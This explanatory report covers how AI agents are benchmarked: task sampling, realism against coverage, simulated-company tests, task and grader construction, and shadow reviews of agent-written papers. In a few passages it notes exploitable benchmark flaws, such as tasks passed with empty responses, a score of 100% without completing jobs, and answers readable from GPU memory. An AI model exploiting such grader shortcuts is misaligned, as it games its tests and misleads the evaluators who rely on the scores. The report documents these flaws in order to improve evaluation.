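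Ndzomga reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserved the rankings of agents. In the hardest of his tests, the best selection method still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of their scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. The result is compatible with the scaffold effects that Hardy and colleagues found, because Ndzomga ranked complete agents rather than the models inside them.

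A subset of tasks that preserves the ranking of agents doesn't necessarily consist of consequential tasks. The rule selects tasks by difficulty, so it keeps a trivial formatting job that half the agents fail and drops a bank transfer that 98% of agents complete, although a bank may care most about the 2% that fail. It also removes every task that no agent has yet solved, including those an evaluator would use to look for a new ability. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark after a major advance in agents' abilities.

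Stored logs from earlier agents can reduce the number of tasks needed even further. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) used a language model to summarise how each agent approached a task, then predicted a new agent's full score from how closely its approach resembled those of earlier agents. The prediction also used the pattern of passes and failures. The table shows the average error in percentage points when none of the earlier agents used the same family of models as the new one.

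| Randomly chosen tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None: predict the average of earlier agents | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The errors are small for so few tasks, but much of the information comes from the results of 107 earlier agents on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench. An estimate based only on the new agent's result on one task would be off by an average of 44 points on SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator who writes a long new task has no earlier results to draw on, and an agent that works in an unfamiliar way may not resemble any of the earlier ones.

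### The same problem in tests of people

Schools faced a similar choice around 1990, when American reformers wanted to supplement multiple-choice tests with practical tasks that made pupils apply what they knew. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) studied 186 pupils aged about 10 to 12 who each completed three science investigations. The pupils compared the absorbency of paper towels, used batteries and bulbs to work out what was inside sealed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry, light or dark surroundings.

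Trained examiners judged the pupils' investigations consistently, though critics had worried that they would disagree about such complex work. The main source of error was that a pupil who did well on one investigation could do badly on the next. Shavelson and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics and in practical job tests for US Marines and Navy personnel, and concluded that a dependable score requires many tasks.

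A later reanalysis qualified the explanation. Most pupils had attempted each task only once, so the researchers could not tell whether a pupil who did poorly was bad at the task or having a bad day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) concludes that both contributed to the variation in scores. Testing an agent only once on each task leaves the same ambiguity.

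Medical schools found an even weaker connection between tasks. In the 1960s, examiners began to test clinical reasoning with paper simulations in which a student had to work through a patient's problem. According to van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019), in *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, students' scores on different problems had correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2. *Clinical Reasoning* (2016) reports little consistency even between cases with the same diagnosis. If the average correlation between cases is r, the reliability of a score from n cases is

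reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A single case, however lifelike, has a reliability of no more than 0.2. An examiner would need 16 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8 if each case has a reliability of 0.2, and 36 if each has a reliability of 0.1.

Tests of agents show similar correlations. In the eight benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30. By the same formula, ranking those agents with a reliability of 0.8 would take about 10 tasks if the correlation were 0.30 and about 130 if it were 0.03. The agents ranged from weak to strong, so ranking a few agents of similar ability would take more tasks. The warning from human testing seems to apply to agents too, at least for ranking.

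The analogy is weaker in other respects. A pupil remembers the first attempt at a task, but an evaluator can reset an agent and run it on the same task many times, which makes it much easier to separate bad luck from a lack of ability. On the other hand, a tester can change which agent comes first by swapping the scaffold, and pupils have nothing quite like a scaffold. Developers can also train an agent on thousands of imitations of one task, which would make success on that task an even poorer guide to success on others.

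The practical tests were also much shorter than the tasks in open-world evaluations. A two-week project contains many different problems, so it may reveal more about general ability than a 15-minute experiment. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (2022) provides some support for this. It reports that differences between cases accounted for at most 2% of the variation in a Korean exam, while most of the variation came from the separate items that examiners scored within each case. Scoring many steps of one long task might therefore add useful information about an agent. But the steps depend on one another, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones, so a hundred scored steps provide much less information than a hundred separate tasks.

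### One success and one failure

Despite these sampling problems, a single success like the one in the iOS app experiment refutes the claim that no agent can do a task, if the evaluator has ruled out a faulty grader, a copied answer and decisive help from a person.

A single failure is strong evidence only against a claim of near-perfection. If a seller says an agent succeeds at a job 99% of the time, a failure on the first attempt should make the buyer suspicious, since it would have only a 1% chance of happening if the claim were true. But after that one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate still runs from 0% to 97.5%, so the agent may well be able to do the job.

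An agent that fails a task once may solve it on a retry. In the repeated runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, DeepSWE-preview would have solved about 28% of the tasks it first failed within four more attempts. The figure was about 35% for Devstral 2, the strongest model they tested. An evaluator would have to see 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that an agent's success rate on a task is below 5%. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to the scaffold, budget and instructions used in the test, and another team might succeed with the same model by changing any of them.

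## How realism and coverage trade off

A score can have a narrow confidence interval whether or not the tasks resemble the job. A shop could test an agent on a thousand simulated refunds and still not know how it would handle customers who are angry, confused or lying.

### From a score to real work

In 1999, Kane, Crooks and Cohen, who studied educational tests, described the reasoning behind a performance test as a chain of inferences. The table applies their chain to an agent that handles refunds.

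| Inference | From | To | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | What the agent did | A score | The grader passes a refund that broke the shop's policy |
| Generalisation | The score | The average on all tasks of that kind | The evaluator happened to choose easy refunds |
| Extrapolation | That average | Success in the real job | Real customers leave out details that simulated ones always give |

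Crooks, Kane and Cohen had earlier listed eight finer stages, from administering the test to the impact of the decision someone makes with the result.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that the evidence a test requires should depend on how its scores will be interpreted. The claim that an agent passed 60% of the retail tasks in τ-bench requires only sound scoring, but the claim that it would handle 60% of a company's customer requests requires all three inferences.

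Using many short tasks strengthens generalisation because luck in the choice of tasks averages out, while using realistic tasks strengthens extrapolation because the test is closer to the job. Kane, Crooks and Cohen advised testers to give most attention to the weakest inference, since the whole argument is only as strong as that inference. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore needs a rough idea of whether more error comes from the choice of tasks or from the difference between the test and the job.

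### Two ways to spend $10,000

Suppose an agent succeeds at 50% of the real jobs an employer has in mind, and an evaluator has $10,000 to estimate that rate. The evaluator could run 1,000 short tasks at $10 each, whose average success rate differs from the real one by 20 percentage points, or 10 realistic tasks at $1,000 each, whose average differs by only 2 points.

These numbers are invented, but the prices are plausible. Software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The article also describes a $2,600 run on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code.

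If b is the bias, p the success rate and n the number of tasks, the typical error (the root mean square error) is

typical error = √(b² + p(1 − p) / n)

For the short tasks, chance contributes about 1.6 points of error and bias contributes 20, so the typical error is about 20 points. For the realistic tasks, chance contributes about 15.8 points and bias contributes 2, so the typical error is about 16. The realistic suite is more accurate, though neither estimate is good. If the short tasks had a bias of only 10 points, their typical error would be about 10, and they would be much more accurate than the realistic tasks. At this budget, the two suites are equally accurate when the short tasks have a bias of about 16 points.

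The answer also depends on the size of the budget, as the table shows.

| Budget | Short tasks, bias of 20 points | Short tasks, bias of 10 points | Realistic tasks, bias of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 21 points | 11 points | 50 points |
| $10,000 | 20 points | 10 points | 16 points |
| $100,000 | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |

A larger budget barely reduces the short suite's error, because that error is nearly all bias and more tasks of the same kind don't reduce bias. If the bias is 20 points, realistic tasks are the better choice above a budget of $6,250. If it is 10 points, the threshold is about $26,000. A student with a small grant and a company about to automate a department could therefore reasonably choose different kinds of tasks to test the same agent.

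In practice the evaluator doesn't know b. An evaluator who knew it exactly could subtract it and would have no reason to buy realistic tasks. The evaluator can estimate b by running some tasks in both versions. Suppose the agent passes 70% of short tasks and 50% of realistic ones, and never passes a realistic version after failing the short one. The evaluator could spend $9,090 on nine tasks in both versions and the remaining $910 on 91 more short tasks. Subtracting the average drop on the nine pairs from the average on the 91 gives an estimate with a typical error of about 14 points, a little better than 16. The nine pairs would measure the 20-point drop only to within about 13 points, so a small paired test can reveal a large bias but can't correct for it precisely.

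### Why rankings tolerate more bias

A buyer who only wants to know which of two agents is better can often ignore a bias that affects both equally. Suppose the agents succeed at 55% and 50% of real jobs, but each scores 20 points higher on short tasks, at 75% and 70%. The difference is still five points. With 1,000 short tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so the better agent will almost always come first. With ten realistic tasks, the standard error is about 22 points, and the agents would tie or the weaker one would come first about half the time.

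However, the bias has to be the same for both agents. If short tasks add 20 points to the weaker agent's score but only 12 to the stronger one's, the weaker agent scores 70% and the stronger one 67%. A larger suite of short tasks would then make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. Unequal bias is likely when one developer has trained heavily on tasks like those in the suite, or when the scaffold suits one model better. Even an equal bias can be a problem if the short tasks are so easy that both agents score near the maximum.

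### The same work inside a longer project

The size of the bias depends on what the short tasks leave out. In many suites, the agent starts each task with a clean environment and correct inputs. In real work, it would more often start with its own earlier output, which may contain errors.

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests this with 32 everyday projects collected from people of varied backgrounds. Each project has subtasks spread across a simulated world of 70 web applications, and a run can last thousands of steps. Later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculated values and files. For example, a travel booking might depend on a budget worked out earlier. Programs check the final state of the applications, and graders with rubrics assess the files the agent produced, using an average of 195 criteria per project.

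The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks in a minimal scaffold and 38.5% in a more elaborate one, but no combination of model and scaffold completed a whole project. Given those subtask rates, this is unsurprising. An agent with a 38.5% chance of completing each subtask would complete all of five independent subtasks less than 1% of the time, so it would probably complete none of the 32 projects. Zero successes in 32 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to 11% (exact 95% interval).

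Chua ran a set of subtasks both alone and inside the projects, with the same scoring criteria, and agents did substantially worse inside the projects. Because the work and the grading were the same, harder subtasks or stricter graders can't explain the difference. The agents may have built on their own earlier mistakes, such as by booking hotels that fit a budget they had gotten wrong, or they may have lost track of their instructions over thousands of steps. An employer could reduce the first problem by having someone check the work between stages, but that would help less with an agent that forgets what it was asked to do.

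Software projects show a similar drop. In OpenHands' *EvoClaw* benchmark, agents repeatedly extend one codebase, so their earlier choices affect their later work. *EvoClaw* reports that leading agents often score above 80% on isolated coding tasks, but the best system in the first release scored 38% overall in continuous development. If the isolated scores come from different tasks, this is weaker evidence than the HandsOffBench comparison, because the continuous tasks may simply be harder.

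A low score on whole projects can also come from strict scoring rather than from any extra difficulty in long work. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding platform Replit uses to choose its models. Agents build 17 web products through a series of 241 feature requests. A separate agent then tests each finished product in a browser, using 544 test plans in all, and a build passes only if it passes every plan for that product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

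Each product has 32 plans on average. If an agent had an independent 98% chance of passing each plan, it would pass all 32 about 52% of the time. The reported 65% is higher, presumably because failures cluster in the same builds. The 98% and the 65% therefore reflect much the same ability, but the first is relevant to a customer who can repair a broken page, and the second to one who can't read code and needs the whole product to work.

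ViBench also shows how quickly a measured gap between short and long tasks can go out of date. Across three releases of one model family, the chance of delivering a working public product in one attempt rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. An evaluator who relied on the gap measured on the oldest model would have badly underestimated the newest.

### Thousands of tasks, few kinds of work

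The budget example treated the cheap suite's 1,000 tasks as a random sample of one kind of work. A large suite can be far from a random sample if its tasks repeat each other or come from a few fields.

Wang and colleagues measured how much a task count can mislead by mapping 43 benchmarks onto US occupations. They used a language model to assign each task to one or more of 23 job families, such as legal work or management, and to skills from a list of 41, such as getting information. A benchmark's coverage is the share of these categories that include at least one of its tasks. Two people checked a sample of 90 assignments and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

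| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena: workplace software | 16,833 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| WebShop: online shopping | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| SWE-bench: software repairs | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| GAIA: questions for a general assistant | 466 | 47.8% | 26.8% |
| GDPval: professional work products | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany: office work in a simulated firm | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
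| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

GDPval has only 220 tasks, but it covered more skills than any other benchmark in the study and tied with GAIA for the most job families. WebShop has more than 50 times as many tasks and covered only two of the 23 families. For the larger benchmarks, Wang and colleagues mapped a sample, usually of about 300 tasks, and stopped when further tasks rarely added a new category. Sampling may have made the figures for those benchmarks slightly low, but not by enough to explain such large differences.

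OpenAI's GDPval combines realism with broad coverage, but it required experts' time to both build and grade. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience vetted them, as Fortune (2025) reports. Expert graders then compared the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them.

A category counts as covered in this sense even if it has only one task. Spreading 220 tasks evenly over 44 occupations gives five per occupation. If an agent passes three of the five accounting tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate in accounting runs from 15% to 95%. GDPval can therefore support claims about professional desk work on average, but almost none about a particular profession.

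Tasks in the other benchmarks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% and 0.3% of benchmark examples fall in those fields. The benchmarks also rarely test skills that involve dealing with other people. The researchers attribute these gaps to convenience.

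Evaluators can correct some of this imbalance by reweighting, but they lose much of the benefit of a large suite. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tasks are programming, but programming is only 10% of the work being measured. If the evaluator weights each group by its share of the work, the average is about as stable as an equally weighted average of 123 tasks. Adding another thousand programming tasks would barely make it more stable. Reweighting also can't correct for a field that has no tasks.

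### Near-duplicates

Tasks can also repeat each other within one field. Returning a water bottle and returning a lamp look like different tasks, but an agent completes both by looking up the customer, looking up the order and issuing the return. *A Matter of TASTE* therefore defines coverage by tool sequences, the ordered lists of tools that a correct solution uses. The distance between two tasks is the total weight of the edits needed to turn one list into the other, so the two returns have a distance of zero. Replacing a tool with a similar one, such as a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights, counts as 0.33, and adding or removing a tool counts as 1.

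The TASTE method starts from the tools a task will require, whereas builders usually write a customer's story first and then work out which tools it requires. A statistical model proposes 2,000 plausible tool sequences for each domain, and a clustering step picks 50 or 114 that differ from each other. A language model writes a customer, a request and database records around each one. An agent then tries to solve the task with partial hints, to confirm that a solution exists. Finally, the method makes the task harder by having the simulated customer speak less clearly and adding misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

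The researchers applied this to τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom customers, and kept the number of tasks the same. The average distance between tasks rose by up to 124%, and the share of distinct tool combinations rose by up to 111%. Scores fell steeply. Gemini 3 Flash passed 82% to 94% of the original tasks, depending on the domain and the simulated customer, but 28% to 61% of the new ones.

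Some of that drop comes from difficulty that was added deliberately, so not all of it is evidence that the original suite was too narrow. A version with the new sequences but without the awkward customers and decoy records would separate the two effects.

A varied suite can also be unrepresentative. If nine in ten of a shop's customers want a simple return, a suite of near-identical returns gives a fair estimate of the agent's average success there, while a suite of 114 different procedures gives too much weight to rare ones. The varied suite is more useful for finding requests the agent can't handle. In *A Matter of TASTE*, tasks are meant to reflect common patterns of tool use, but a language model judged which tool sequences were plausible without any record of how often real customers make each request.

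### A simulated company

Simulation might let evaluators avoid the trade-off. A program can compress months of work into hours and run again at little cost, so evaluators could use many long, connected tasks.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional software company with $1 million in cash and no customers, for 500 simulated days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, negotiates with large clients and writes code to query the company's 19 database tables. It can't see what customers are willing to pay or how satisfied they are, and has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. Money spent on research may take weeks to pay off, rivals raise customers' expectations, and the economy moves in cycles. The score is the cash left at the end, and a negative balance at any point ends the run.

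Almost all outcomes in the simulation follow fixed rules. For example, a customer subscribes if the product's quality is high enough for its price. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness they saw in Vending-Bench, an earlier simulation in which a language model played the supplier and could reward an agent for unrealistic promises.

They also wrote a simple rule that runs the company without a language model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes results from June 2026, in which this rule beat all but three of 14 models. In a revised version the next month, it beat all 16. The table shows the best of three runs for each model.

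| Manager | Final cash, June version | Final cash, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None reported | $11.31 million |
| Simple rule | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

The same models' results differ greatly between the versions, while the rule's result is identical. Luck could explain part of this. In the revised results, GPT-5.6 Sol finished second because of one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The June figures were also flawed, because one of Claude Fable 5's runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in Fable 5's other two runs. A change in the scaffold or the simulator may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, neither column reliably measures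 how well a model runs even this one company.

Scoring the best of three runs also favours models that take large risks, though few owners would choose a manager by its best run alone. Qwen 3.7 Max avoided bankruptcy in all three runs, but its best result was $365,000. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt twice, but its best result was about 30 times higher.

The simple rule had the benefit of hindsight, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings and reported the most profitable one. An agent has to learn the market while its money runs out, so earning less than the rule reflects less badly on it than it might seem. The comparison helps in judging how much more the agents could have made, since it shows that a fixed strategy could have earned $15.76 million, but it doesn't show that a manager without hindsight would have found that strategy.

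Length alone doesn't explain the agents' difficulties. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents so, no model finished with more cash than it started with. The scaffold also made a large difference. Claude Fable 5 did better in a minimal scaffold than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better in the minimal scaffold than in Codex. The minimal scaffold cleared the agent's history every simulated week and kept only a memory file.

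### One company and many

Chen and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so the three runs repeat one task and don't measure variation between markets. Cost is not the main obstacle to adding markets. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265, so $10,000 would pay for about 37 such runs, each with a different seed.

*CEO Arena* (2026) takes that approach with another company simulation. It covers 53 markets with eight companies in each, for a total of 424 company histories, and a company that survives can change its policies 72 times. Companies in the same market share its booms and slumps, so the results carry less information than results from 424 independent companies would. They still support a much stronger claim about the simulated world than three runs in one market would.

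Long tasks can also come in large numbers. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 tasks, generated by chaining business procedures together in seven simulated environments. As the workload grew, agents more often submitted failed answers with much of the work undone and some of their allowed actions unused. A single long task could have revealed this failure, but not that it becomes more common as the work gets longer. But tasks built from seven sets of rules have much in common, and another business might be quite different.

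More seeds and tasks help results generalise within a simulator, but not to real companies. In the budget formula, they raise n and leave b unchanged. The simulator represents NovaMind's product as a single number for quality, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge ideas for changing a product. They also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising to keep runs affordable. They still describe the agent as facing the same challenges as a human chief executive, which is too strong for a company without staff or investors.

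*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) presents a different benchmark with the same name and makes more cautious claims. Its 13 scenarios, set in seven invented companies, test how a model reallocates resources between parts of a business. The researchers consider this sample large enough to identify systematic failures but too small to generalise across industries and types of organisation.

NovaMind can support a similar claim. An agent that repeatedly bankrupts a company with stable rules and full accounts has shown a weakness in planning that would probably matter in a real firm too, where the rules change and the accounts have gaps. Success would be harder to interpret. An agent that made $100 million from NovaMind would have learned how this market works, but an investor would still want to see it deal with a security breach, a resignation or a product nobody wants at any price.

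## Writing and grading a consequential task

NovaMind's simulator keeps exact accounts, so a program can grade 500 days of management by reading one number. Most consequential work doesn't produce such a number. To test an agent on a factory's purchasing plan or a research paper, someone has to write down what counts as success, and a person or a program has to judge whether the agent's work meets that standard.

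Zhu and colleagues' two conditions for a sound test can fail separately. Some of τ-bench's airline tasks lack task validity, because an agent passed them with empty responses, without the ability they were meant to test. SWE-bench Verified lacks outcome validity, because a patch can pass every test without fixing the bug if the tests miss an important case. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong as a result.

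Such faults are common. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark that scores agents in freelance fees, an agent could score 100% without completing any job. Other faults lower scores. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, limits on requests to the benchmark's own websites stopped agents from finishing.

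### Many steps and many right answers

An exam question needs only text and an answer key. An agent task also needs working software and a way to grade files, messages or database changes, and a longer task usually needs more of each. Each additional account or tool can accidentally make the task impossible or leave a shortcut open. KernelBench, for example, left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent could read them.

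Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a careful author has a 1% chance of getting each check in a grader wrong. A grader with five checks has a 95% chance of having no errors, but one with 120 checks has only a 30% chance.

Long tasks also tend to have many acceptable outcomes. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) describes two customers who each order ten units of a product when the warehouse holds five. Two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent can use either supplier and give the stock to either customer, so there are at least four correct results, and more if it can place the orders on different days. A grader like τ-bench's, which compares the final database with one that annotators prepared, would accept only one of them. The task's builder could add instructions until only one result is correct, but then the agent would no longer make the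 choices that the job involves.

Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves the task, to prove it can be solved, and investigating odd results. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. Odd results are harder to notice when an evaluator has only one task, because there are no others to compare it with.

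### Hours of work per task

TheAgentCompany took roughly 3,000 person-hours to build, according to Rana and Ivanov. It has 175 tasks, so each took about 17 hours on average. At that rate, a suite of 1,000 tasks would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

Human baselines, the measured performance of skilled people on the same tasks, take even more work. For RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of seven machine-learning research problems, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, a total of 568 hours, or about 81 hours per problem. METR still lacks measured human times for most of its longest tasks.

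Builders can cut these costs by reusing existing work, as SWE-bench does with old bug reports, or by generating tasks with software. With either method, the grading criteria may not match the task's instructions.

### One source for the task and its grader

A task has four parts: the instruction, the starting environment, a reference solution and the grader. If different people or programs write them separately, each part may describe a slightly different job. Rana and Ivanov call this artifact drift. For instance, the instruction might ask for delivery by Friday while the grader accepts Monday, and nobody may notice until an agent delivers late and passes.

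Their method, Anchor, produces all four parts from one specification. An expert describes a business procedure, and an engineer turns it into a mathematical program that contains the decisions, the rules and the goal, such as minimizing spending. Software then fills in order sizes, prices and deadlines, and a solver either finds a provably best plan or rejects the case. The solved program generates the instruction, the starting database, the reference solution and the grader, so changing a deadline in the program changes it in all four.

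Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to build ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, software that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. Ten practitioners spent a total of about 20 hours in interviews and another 20 reviewing early tasks, or about eight minutes of expert time per finished task, excluding the engineers' time. The 300 tasks come from only 29 patterns of work, so they cover much less than 300 independently written tasks would.

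An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, and the solver's own solution received full marks on all of them. In 16,159 runs, no agent met every constraint and beat the supposed best plan. These checks are good evidence that the four parts agree, but they could not reveal a business rule that the practitioners forgot to mention, because it would be missing from all four. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge this limit. Because of it, the 20 hours of expert review matter more than their small share of the work suggests.

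The method also narrows the choice of tasks, because it works well for decisions that leave a complete record in a database but poorly for negotiation or persuasion. The instructions in ERP-Bench are more explicit than many real requests at work, because grading is fair only if the agent knows the rules. Anchor therefore makes long tasks cheaper and their grades more consistent, but it also makes the tasks somewhat less realistic.

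### Research graded by people who know the answer

No solver can certify the best possible research paper, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents' papers graded by people who had already spent months on the same question. They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on the central question of each paper without seeing the paper itself. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

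Other researchers have sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. But when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Agents also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only those accepted.

One of the two questions, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was whether one can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate in use, without being given the right answers.

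The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for graphics processors, and full web access. The six days included a 24-hour extension, one of a few human interventions. The agents could also send their drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors helped set the budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach.

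The human reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The engineering was much better than the research. The agents repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The surveys of earlier work impressed the reviewers, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agent working on the alarm tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

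Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is worth publishing | The agents tested ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative response to criticism | The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft, and they mostly responded by adding caveats |
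| Failure to start again | The agent working on the alarm ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction after that |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent |
| Drift from instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review |

To test whether the model or the scaffold caused the failures, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a dataset with a real shift, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. The result makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but the team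 repeated only one of the two questions.

### How far to trust the reviewers

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. They also had ties to the experiment. Nguyen and the reviewers from the UK institute co-authored the evaluation, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of its five-person core team, helped write the original paper on the alarm.

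Kirgis and colleagues disclose a further bias. Some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon, and the team chose the questions and set-up and interpreted the logs. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck on their first conclusions. As a safeguard, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median prediction was that the agents had a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. The team also published the reviews and logs, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question whose original paper was still private.

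Bias probably doesn't explain these two rejections, because the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms and anyone can check the page counts. But bias could easily decide the outcome for a better paper. Future evaluators could guard against this by also giving the reviewers another human team's paper on the same question, without telling them which was which.

Such a paper would also help with task validity. The original work took months, and nobody measured what a good researcher could do in six days. If most good researchers would also fail in that time, an agent's failure is weak evidence that it can't do research. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents running Claude didn't use the resources they had, and that the reviewers mainly objected to poor choices. This defence is reasonable for the two main runs but less convincing for the repeat, in which the agent ran out of money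 before it could properly scale up its solution.

Shadow evaluations would also be hard to run in large numbers. Each one needs an unpublished study and an author willing to spend time on a careful review, and the question loses much of its value once the original paper is online.

### Where to set the pass mark

Graders often divide a long piece of work into separate criteria and then have to decide how many an agent must meet. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) presents a benchmark of 91 tasks in four simulated business projects. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months writing the tasks. An agent might have to search hundreds of emails, chat messages and spreadsheets to prepare a financial model or a board presentation.

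At the launch in June, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. A company could truthfully advertise it as the best model on the benchmark even though it almost never finished a job.

Which figure matters depends on how the work will be used. An analyst who plans to revise a draft can use one that meets most of the criteria. A manager who intends to send it straight to the board needs the stricter figure, the share of results that meet every criterion. That figure can still mislead, because a misplaced heading rules out a perfect score just as a wrong forecast does. It also depends on how finely the author divides the work. If the agent's work stays the same, adding ten criteria can lower the share of perfect results but not raise it.

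AA-Briefcase also compares the models' work in pairs for quality of analysis and presentation, and combines these comparisons with the results on the criteria in an Elo rating. The rating ranks the models but doesn't show whether even the best report is fit to use. By December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1811, and Claude Fable 5 was no longer among the top 15 entries. The newer models probably complete more than 3% of the tasks, but their ratings don't show how many.

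When some errors matter far more than others, grading can penalize them more heavily. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives zero to any task that contains a material hallucination (an important invented claim), even if the work meets every other criterion. Similarly, in Rana and Ivanov's ERP-Bench, an agent that breaks a stated constraint loses all credit for saving money. Agents met every constraint in 25.9% of runs and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. When they met the constraints, their plans were usually close to the best, so a company using these agents should worry more about missed deadlines and broken supplier rules than about overspending.

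### Faults in large suites

The graders in large suites run in minutes, but they can be wrong too. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original SWE-bench had many faulty tasks. In 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500. In 2026 it audited 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

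OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems audited, or about 82. Even if the other 362 were sound, at least 16% of the suite would be faulty. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem concerned diagrams that ignored Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem, so a correct fix with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features absent from the description.

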